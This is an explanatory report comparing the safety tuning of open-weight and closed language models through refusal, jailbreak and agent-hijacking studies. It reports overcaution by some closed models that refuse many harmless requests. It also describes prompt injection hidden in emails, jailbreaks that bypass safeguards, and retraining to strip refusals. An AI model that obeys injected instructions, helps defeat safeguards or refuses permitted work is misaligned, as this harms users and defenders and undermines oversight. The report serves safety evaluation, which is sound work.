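# Why open-weight research models often have weaker safety tuning than commercial models of similar capability

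## Open weights, safety tuning and what makes two models peers

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights private, so people can use the model only through the developer's own service or that of a licensed host. Anthropic's Claude is one such closed model. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. These open-weight models often decline fewer harmful requests than closed models of similar ability. Some tests find a large difference and others almost none, and the result depends largely on which two systems a tester compares and in what condition.

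A fully open model comes with its training data, code and recipe as well as its weights, so that other people can repeat or study the training. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies that release weights, and the nonprofits EleutherAI and Ai2 among the organizations that also release the data, code and recipe. NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models. Full openness is rare among the best-known models. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

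### How an assistant is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight models trained on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and needed 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

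Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training strengthens the tendencies that earned high scores. The scores may come from people or from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, describes reinforcement learning from human ratings as well established but warns that the ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete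 or systematically wrong. Developers combine these stages in different ways, and some leave one out.

Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care. Developers can do it at any stage of post-training. A supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset may include harmful requests paired with refusals. A preference dataset may rank a refusal above an answer that complies. In reinforcement learning, harmful answers can receive low scores. Developers may also write attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

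A developer can also remove dangerous material earlier, from the pretraining text. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, mainly with hazardous biological knowledge. Filtering does not replace safety tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which filtering out whole scientific domains gave models fairly durable protection, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, did not. A model that has never read about a pathogen may be unable to help with it, but it still needs post-training to decline a request for a threatening letter.

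### Two layers of safeguard

Trained refusal is a model-level safeguard because it is built into the weights. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include input and output filters, monitoring for patterns of misuse, and account bans. Developers of closed models commonly use both kinds because one safeguard may catch what another misses.

Suppose someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The question is harmless, and a good answer prevents accidents. On a closed service, a filter might scan the message, classify it as being about toxic fumes and let it pass. The model then writes an answer, and its safety tuning affects how it describes the danger. Another filter might check the answer before it reaches the user. The service may also keep a record under the user's account, which the developer can suspend if later messages reveal a harmful purpose.

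Suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and asks it the same question on a home computer. The only step left is the model's own answer. No filter runs unless the user installs one, the developer sees no record, and there is no account to suspend. The safety tuning is part of the weights, so the answer may be just as careful as before. But the user can keep training the model, without the developer knowing, until the tuning no longer has any effect.

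A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI called its document for that model a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model and decide how to protect them.

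The safety of an open-weight model depends partly on where someone runs it, though. Its developer or another company may offer it as an online service with added filters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of a Chinese model and ran them on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which cautions that tests through a hosted service might give different results.

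### Who publishes a "research model"

Universities, nonprofits and public bodies publish models largely so that others can study or build on them. Examples include Ai2's OLMo and a Swiss national model that, according to Mozilla, a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and code. EleutherAI's Pythia, a family of base models for studying how training works, has no safety tuning because it was never meant to be an assistant.

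Companies release weights as part of a business. Z.ai, the developer of GLM, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Some companies, like some nonprofits, go beyond open weights and publish fully open models, as Hugging Face does with SmolLM.

Hobbyists retrain weights that others have published. Many do so for harmless reasons, such as to get a writing style they prefer, but Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Several people may retrain the same model in turn, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for how it behaves.

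A "research model" may be one built by a research institution, built for research or used in research. DeepSeek is a company, but outside researchers could do safety work on a system close to the frontier after it released R1. A hobbyist's altered copy of a model also counts if someone uses it to study how refusal works. The ambiguity matters because a low refusal rate has a different explanation in each case. Pythia never had safety tuning, a company may have done little of it, and a hobbyist may have removed it on purpose.

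### Refusal, over-refusal and attack success

The simplest measure of safety tuning is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Measuring it requires deciding what counts as declining. CAISI had other models grade each response and reported the share that were "fully compliant". It also measured how much relevant detail each response contained, because a model can appear to comply and still provide nothing useful.

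A refusal rate means little without the rate of over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that refused the question about household cleaners would be over-refusing. A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so a fair test also includes harmless requests.

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour sought. A jailbreak is an adversarial attempt to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The rate depends heavily on how testers count. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is about one half when p is only 7%. The same model could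 therefore have a reported rate of 7% or about 50%, depending on whether testers counted single tries or sets of ten. The rate also depends on the choice of attack. CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, which gives a higher figure than an average over all 30 would.

### Matching models by capability

A weak model can look safe because it is incompetent. When asked for something dangerous, it may try to comply but produce nonsense, which a grader looking for useful detail will mark as safe. The safety gap therefore means the difference in measured safety between an open-weight model and a closed capability peer, which is a closed model that scores about the same on the same capability tests. The two models can differ in size and release date.

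CAISI identifies peers with a statistical method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model completes the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The method estimates all the values of θ and δ together from the results of many models on many tasks, and two models with nearly equal θ are peers. Which models are peers depends on the tasks used. CAISI's estimates put GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, but with Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity.

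Because the best closed models are ahead, the closed peer of a leading open-weight model is usually some months older. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

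The lower end of the estimate comes from 70 short tasks, with difficulty ranging from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. On one of these, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier, so the estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro.

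AISI regards the network exercises as weaker evidence because there are few of them, and says its results do not extend to other capabilities. It also did not publish the 2025 evaluations behind the older figure, so the narrowing is harder for outsiders to check. Later results leave it unclear whether the lag has kept shrinking. In a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), the newer Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the same 32-step exercise, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 had a cyber lag of six to seven months, measured on a different scale.

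Estimates of the lag in general capability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time from the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of the open model's weights. The lag was roughly two to six months for several flagship releases and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. The choice of test can affect the estimate more than the choice of model. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune for questions they can see. On these figures, public tests match an open-weight model with a newer and stronger closed model than private tests do, and may overstate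 the open-weight model's capability.

Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones in capability, a tester who compares this month's best open-weight model with this month's best closed one is comparing unequal models. If the tester matches them by capability instead, the comparison is between a new open-weight model and an older closed one, whose safeguards may reflect older practice.

### What a raw comparison mixes together

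A measured difference in safety between peer models can have three sources: the open-weight model may have had less safety tuning, it may lack the system-level safeguards that surround the closed one, or a user may have removed the safeguards it had. As a hypothetical example, suppose a closed service refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and the same model without its filters refuses 85. An open-weight peer refuses 70 as released and 5 after a hobbyist retrains it. Of the 90-point difference between the closed service and the retrained copy, 10 points come from the missing filters, 65 from the hobbyist's retraining, and 15 from the difference in how much safety tuning the two developers did.

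The relevant figure depends on the purpose. A hospital worried about attackers has reason to care about all 90 points, because attackers can choose the altered copy. The 15-point figure is more useful for studying whether costly data, benchmark incentives or release norms lead developers to do less safety tuning.

Published comparisons seldom isolate the difference due to safety tuning alone. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared an open-weight rival with "safeguarded Claude models" from their own company, Anthropic, so the comparison reflected any protections around Claude as well as its training. CAISI says that in its safety tests the American models ran with their system-level safeguards on, the open-weight models ran with none added, and no model had its trained refusals removed. The resulting difference includes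 the effects of both tuning and filters, but not of tampering. A cleaner test would send the same requests to the open-weight model as released and to the closed model with its filters off. Most outside testers cannot do this because they have access only to the public service. CAISI had versions of several closed models with the system-level safeguards disabled, but it used them to measure capability.

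## Tests of individual open-weight models against closed ones

CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after Z.ai released the weights, and called the safety results mixed. The model was hard for outsiders to hijack while it worked as an agent, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it did not refuse to try to develop working exploits, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

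### What CAISI measured

GLM-5.2 is comparable in capability to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. CAISI's safety tests left out GPT-5.2 and compared GLM-5.2 with the closed models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are well ahead of GLM-5.2 at developing exploits but roughly level with it on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Opus 4.8 90.9% and GPT-5.5 95.5%. The biology comparison is therefore more even than the models' overall rankings suggest.

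CAISI wrote 30 single-message cyber requests about planning attacks, building malicious code, sabotage and evading defences. Each one stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of them. Compliance stayed low when CAISI added the public jailbreak that worked best on the model, and the answers tended to become less detailed.

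The exploit tasks included no such statement of purpose. CAISI took ten of them from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards also allow exploit development.

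Z.ai's safety tuning thus seems to depend more on the user's stated purpose than on the task itself. This may be a reasonable choice, because a security engineer assessing how serious a flaw is may need to build the same exploit as an attacker, and the technical task alone doesn't show which of them is asking. It may also be a weakness, because an attacker can leave the purpose out.

CAISI tested biology with a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered a larger share of them than the American models, and in more detail, but a smaller share than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer could score as well as a correct one. It also did not report over-refusal, so the American models may have refused, or answered in less detail, some questions that a biology student could reasonably ask.

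Agent hijacking is a different kind of failure, because the user's request is harmless and the harmful instruction comes from someone else. For instance, an agent sorting a user's email might obey commands hidden in a message. CAISI ran the models in a simulated office with email, calendar and documents and tried 31 public attacks, choosing the most effective one for each model and situation. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. The automated test covered only one attacker goal and one route into the system, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks.

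### Bare weights against a guarded service

In these tests, the closed models had their system-level safeguards on, including any subject-specific filters their developers had set up. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 had no system-level safeguards.

The effect on the results is easy to write down. Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the open-weight model answers, *c* the share that the closed model would answer without filters, and *f* the share of those answers that the filters stop. The closed service then answers *c*(1 − *f*) of the requests, and the measured difference is

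*a* − *c*(1 − *f*) = (*a* − *c*) + *cf*.

Only the first term, *a* − *c*, reflects the models themselves. The second comes from the filters and can't be negative if they only block. The measured difference is therefore an upper limit on the difference due to safety tuning.

Suppose the open-weight model answers 60% of the harmful requests and the closed service answers 10%. If the closed model would answer only 10% without any filters, tuning accounts for the whole 50-point difference. If it would answer 60% and the filters block five in every six of those answers, tuning accounts for none of the difference. The closed model could even have weaker tuning than the open-weight model, with filters that block enough answers to make up for it.

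This problem does not affect several of CAISI's conclusions. GLM-5.2 had no filter, so every refusal came from its weights, and the contrast between its responses to openly malicious requests and to exploit tasks reflects how Z.ai trained it. The comparisons among open-weight models also hold, because CAISI ran them all in the same way. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, so open-weight developers evidently differ in their safety training. Its resistance to hijacking is harder to attribute to safety tuning, because it was also probably the most capable open-weight model of its time and may have been better at recognizing a trick.

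Z.ai may well have done less safety tuning on biology than Anthropic or OpenAI, but CAISI's figures are not enough to establish this, because they would look the same if the American models had similar tuning and good biology filters.

CAISI's capability scores suggest that filters, more than trained refusals, stop the closed models from developing exploits. CAISI ran these tests with the closed models' filters off but their trained refusals in place. On the full ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. A model that consistently refused to work on exploits would have earned almost nothing. Trained refusal alone evidently did not keep these closed models from doing the work, so GLM-5.2's failure to refuse does not show that it had less safety tuning than they did. However, CAISI did not report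 how often the closed models refused during these runs, and they might have scored higher without trained refusals.

Comparing Z.ai's own hosted service with the American ones would have been a more even test, but CAISI's design is suited to finding out what someone with bad intentions would encounter in practice. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives that reason for also testing closed models through their developers' services and running open-weight models locally without safety classifiers.

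### SaferAI's test of the same model

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found in August 2026 that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

This result differs from CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most of its malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that the two organizations gave the model different kinds of tasks. SaferAI was measuring capability as well as refusals, and tasks written to measure capability usually present a technical problem without stating a criminal purpose. They would resemble CAISI's ten exploit tasks, which GLM-5.2 also never refused. If so, both results are consistent with a model that refuses when the user states a harmful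 aim and otherwise does the task.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models did, while SaferAI saw no refusals. CAISI had picked its questions for their sensitivity, but SaferAI's dual-use tasks, which have legitimate scientific applications, may not have been alarming enough to trigger a refusal.

The same doubt applies to Opus 4.7's refusals as to CAISI's comparison. Anthropic controls access to the model, so the apparently consistent refusals could have come from the model's training, a filter in front of it, or both. SaferAI also lacks a full cyber score for Opus 4.7 because the benchmark was unfinished, which weakens the claim that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind it in that field. The claim is better supported for GPT-5.5, the other closed model in the comparison.

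Refusing every task on a cyber benchmark also hurts defenders, who need help with many of the same tasks. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site where CAISI obtained its copy of GLM-5.2, used the model to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built against one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He opposes any release of weights for models with dangerous capabilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights without publishing a safety framework for the model.

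### An open-weight and a closed model from one developer

Z.ai and Anthropic have different budgets, training data, customers and governments, as well as different policies on publishing weights. OpenAI makes both open-weight and closed models, so comparing one of each removes most of these other differences.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and several closed OpenAI models as agents. They built more than 50 simulated services, including email, payment and customer-record systems, and had each agent work in them under attack. In the 1,998 indirect tasks, a third party tried to hijack an agent doing honest work for its user, while in the 1,878 direct tasks the user was the attacker. They then checked automatically whether the harm, such as an unauthorized payment, had happened in the simulated service.

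An agent consists of a model and a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Chen and colleagues ran some models in OpenAI's Agents SDK framework and others in the OpenClaw framework. The attack success rates below are percentages, and lower is safer.

| Framework | Model | Weights | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | closed | 40.0 | 51.0 |
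| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | closed | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b | open | 28.5 | 46.5 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | closed | 17.7 | 28.9 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | closed | 35.6 | 38.6 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 41.7 | 59.6 |

In the same framework, indirect attacks succeeded 18 percentage points less often against gpt-oss-120b than against GPT-5.2, and direct attacks 12 points less often. With nearly 2,000 tasks of each kind, differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.2 did worse even though any filters on OpenAI's service would have helped it. This result appears to count against the idea that a developer's open-weight models must be easier to misuse than its closed ones. Chen and colleagues still judge gpt-oss-120b insecure, because nearly half of the direct attacks on it succeeded.

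The test probably favoured gpt-oss-120b, because the researchers refined each attack against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, kept the ones that worked, and used them on every agent. GPT-5.2 is the next version of GPT-5.1 and may share many of its weaknesses. Moving GPT-5.2 to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 58.8% to 38.6%, which is lower than the rate for gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's framework. Changing the software around the model therefore made a bigger difference than switching from a closed model to an open-weight one.

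Capability is the larger problem, because Chen and colleagues did not match the models on it. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieved the malicious goal, so an agent that tried and failed to do harm looked safe. If success requires both willingness and ability, two equally willing models would produce the observed rates provided gpt-oss-120b could complete the harmful tasks about 61% as often as GPT-5.2 in the indirect case (28.5 divided by 46.7) and 79% as often in the direct case.

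The results by type of work give some support to the idea that gpt-oss-120b resisted some attacks because it struggled with certain tools, rather than because it had better safety tuning. Indirect attacks on it succeeded 7.2% of the time in office workflows and 15.7% in coding, compared with 63.1% and 79.3% for GPT-5.2. In medical services, they succeeded more often against gpt-oss-120b (62.1%) than against GPT-5.2 (47.2%), and the open-weight model was also more vulnerable in web browsing and telecommunications. Better safety tuning would be more likely to lower the rate in every type of work, whereas trouble with certain tools would lower it sharply in only some. However, Chen and colleagues found that robustness was mostly unrelated to how well the eight agents did harmless work, though eight agents are too few to settle the question for gpt-oss-120b.

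Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents built on open models are more susceptible to direct misuse, citing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of 59.6%, the highest of any agent. The OpenClaw results support this, since direct attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 21 percentage points more often than on GPT-5.2 and 31 points more often than on GPT-5.5. The gap is stronger evidence because Chen and colleagues had refined the attacks on a relative of the two closed models. But GPT-5.2's rate in OpenAI's framework was less than one point lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model, was safer than both. The evidence supports a conclusion about DeepSeek-V4-Pro better than one about open models in general.

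### Direct requests and determined attacks

Chen and colleagues first gave the agents the same malicious goals in plain words, before adding any refined attacks. Almost all of the agents, both open-weight and closed, refused, and success rates were close to zero. A test using only plain requests would have found no safety gap among them.

The contrast is even sharper in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with as many as 99.4% when its safeguards were attacked. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, the developer, had also cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

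A model with weak safety tuning may therefore seldom refuse, or it may refuse reliably until it is attacked. Rare refusals suggest that the developer put little effort into safety tuning or decided that the requests were acceptable. Refusals that fail under attack suggest that the developer trained the model to refuse but did not cover enough attacks in training, or could not make the refusals robust.

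Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seems to belong to the second group. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. After the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against Claude, but filters may have helped block them, so the success rate against GLM-5.3 is more informative than the comparison with Claude.

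Closed models also vary greatly in how well they resist attack. FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that published the Kimi result, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many harmful requests, for each of four closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in those two models.

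Because the spread is so wide, whether a test finds a safety gap can depend on which closed model it uses. An open-weight model might look fragile compared with Claude Fable 5 but ordinary compared with Grok 4.5. However, FAR.AI's estimates apply to whole services, so they do not show which of the four closed models has the strongest safety tuning.

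## Surveys that score many open and closed models

A two-model comparison depends heavily on which closed model the tester picks. Surveys of dozens of models should depend less on any one choice, but they also disagree. In one, the typical open-weight model broke medical ethics when a tester told it to about three times as often as the typical closed model. In another, the two groups' average safety scores differed by one percentage point.

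### Surveys that find a large gap

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 26 closed and 46 open-weight models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received a description of a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, and a list of 11 actions the robot could take. The model then received one harmful instruction and had to choose an action or refuse. The 270 instructions included orders to ignore an emergency alarm and to give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 judged the responses against the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, and a response counted as a violation if it broke any of them.

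The median violation rate was 23.7% for the closed models and 72.8% for the open-weight ones. Claude models averaged 13.5%, while Meta's Llama models averaged 80.7%. Google's closed Gemini models averaged 28.0%, while its much smaller open-weight Gemma models averaged 64.4%. Nakao and Takemoto also gave every model a harmless version of each instruction. Over-refusal averaged 11.9% and had no clear relation to the violation rate across the 72 models, so the closed models did not achieve their low rates by refusing everything. Some closed models were still overcautious, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions.

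The format may have made the gap easier to see. Choosing one of 11 robot actions takes little skill, so even a very small model could carry out any harmful action it didn't refuse.

*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found a similar pattern in biology across 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and answer the other 144. The share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10% to almost all, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, with a low of 75%.

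A developer could reasonably disagree about which of these prompts a model should refuse. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, explain that 149 of the 398 prompts concern dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to ask about, while the other 249 cover the narrow set of topics most relevant to a catastrophe. But a different policy on dual-use research cannot account for the whole result. A model that refused fewer than half of the 398 prompts refused at most 198, so even if all of those refusals were among the 249 most dangerous prompts, it answered at least 51 of them.

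*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) measured both refusal and ability in cybersecurity. The researchers gave seven closed and three open-weight models 430 software flaws and asked each to explain the flaw, demonstrate it and build a working exploit. They treated explanations as safe and exploits as risky, and three security experts rated the demonstrations by how much work each would leave for an attacker. Five of the closed models refused every risky request. The open-weight models rarely refused, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically, so a lack of ability was not making them look safer than they were.

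However, the five strict closed models also refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests. The two closed models that were more lenient were poor at telling high-risk demonstrations from low-risk ones. The survey therefore shows that open and closed models differ greatly in willingness to help but much less in judgment. Saebo and colleagues report that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models during its security breach because closed models refused its requests.

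The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, compared 17 open-weight models with two closed ones, GPT-4o and GPT-5. ADL's *The Safety Divide* used ten prompts on subjects such as Holocaust denial, explosives and untraceable guns, and put each prompt to each model ten times. GPT-4o scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.84 for Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 and 0.57 for Google's Gemma 3. GPT-5, the newer closed model, scored 0.75, lower than Phi-4, the best of these open-weight models.

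The scoring probably accounts for part of GPT-5's low result. ADL searched the responses for phrases typical of refusals, for disclaimers that often come before harmful content, and for harmful keywords. If *r*, *e* and *h* are the rates at which a model's responses contain these, the score is

*w*₁*r* + *w*₂(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)(1 − *h*),

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ vary by prompt. A model that refuses everything has *r* = 1 and *e* = *h* = 0, so it scores 1 whatever the weights are. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 largely in this way, and ADL left it out of most of the results. GPT-5 often gives a partial, high-level answer where GPT-4o would refuse, and a keyword search can mistake an answer that discusses a prejudice critically for one that promotes it. ADL reviewed responses by hand to limit such errors, but describes the study as exploratory and its sample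 of models as unrepresentative.

### Surveys that find a small gap

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five closed and nine open-weight models on a set of public safety benchmarks. The closed models had an average safety rate of 0.7262, and the open-weight models averaged 0.7162. This difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the 0.17 between the best and worst groups of models. The top group included the closed Claude and the open-weight Qwen3, and the bottom group included the closed Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking.

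The choice of benchmarks may have narrowed the difference between open and closed models. Two of them, HaluEval and MedHallu, test whether a model recognizes invented facts, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests. Including them in the average dilutes any difference in refusals. Most of the benchmarks had also been public for a year or more, so developers of both open and closed models had time to train on similar prompts.

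With images, the difference grew to 5.5 points (0.6000 against 0.5450), and the closed models led in all six of the survey's risk categories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety tuning across text and images needs more data and engineering than open developers have put in, though they did not test this. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of media, reports that none of the open models it tested refused an unsafe request or returned an error message, while the leading commercial models had working safeguards.

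*AgentAbstain* (2026) comes closest to comparing models of equal ability. It covers 11 closed and 6 open-weight models working as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other it should hold back, for example because an essential tool has failed. Open and closed models were about equally accurate when they should act, but the closed models were right 9.4 percentage points more often when they should hold back. The difference was at least 13.8 points in three categories where the agent had to discover or weigh the danger during the task.

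The gap between these groups of similar ability is moderate, but the evidence for it is thin. With only 17 models, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the groups were alike. Holding back when a tool fails is also a different skill from refusing a malicious user, so a developer could train one without the other.

### How much of the gap comes from refusals

A model can be safer because it refuses more often or because the answers it does give are less harmful. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, measured both. They put 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines, including chemistry, medicine and law, to 8 open-weight and 11 closed models, without any jailbreaks. A refusal scored zero. An answer scored

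*H* × (*E* + *N*) / 8,

where *H* is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5. *E* and *N* run from 1 to 4. *E* is how complete and usable the instructions are, and *N* is how much they add to what someone could easily find elsewhere. A complete, novel answer to the most hazardous kind of question scores 5.

The closed models refused 58.2% of the questions on average and the open-weight ones 44.0%. The answers they did give had a mean harm of 2.491 for the closed models and 2.626 for the open-weight ones. A model's mean harm over all the questions is the share it answers multiplied by the mean harm of those answers. Applying this to the group averages gives:

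- open-weight: 0.560 × 2.626 ≈ 1.471
- closed: 0.418 × 2.491 ≈ 1.041

The difference is about 0.429. To divide it, hold one factor at the midpoint of the two groups while the other changes:

- refusals: (0.560 − 0.418) × 2.559 ≈ 0.363
- harm of the answers: (2.626 − 2.491) × 0.489 ≈ 0.066

Refusals therefore account for about 85% of the difference. This calculation is approximate because it uses published averages. Li and colleagues' own figures for overall harm, 1.414 and 0.936, differ by 0.478, slightly more than this calculation gives, because models that often refused tended to give more harmful answers when they did answer. OpenAI's closed o3, for example, refused 82.2% of the questions, but its remaining answers had a mean harm of 3.372. Of the 0.478 difference, refusals account for about 76%, the harm of the answers for 14%, and this tendency for the remaining 10%.

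By either calculation, most of the gap comes from how often the models refuse. But some of the closed models' extra refusals were indiscriminate. Li and colleagues also asked 600 harmless questions containing the same alarming words. Averaging their per-model results gives a refusal rate of 32.8% for the closed group and 23.9% for the open-weight group, a difference of 9 points, compared with 14 points on the hazardous questions.

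Refusal rates can also mislead about how harmful an individual model's answers are. GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8% of the hazardous questions, about as few as Llama 3.1 70B (17.7%), but its answers were the least harmful of any in the two groups. But it answered so many questions that its overall harm, 1.440, was slightly above the open-weight average.

The averages also depend on which models are in the sample. The two open-weight models that refused least were Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Scout. Without them, the open-weight refusal rate would rise from 44.0% to 53.6%, less than five points below the closed average. The gap in overall harm would shrink less, from 0.48 to 0.34, because the Llama models' answers were milder than those of the other open-weight models.

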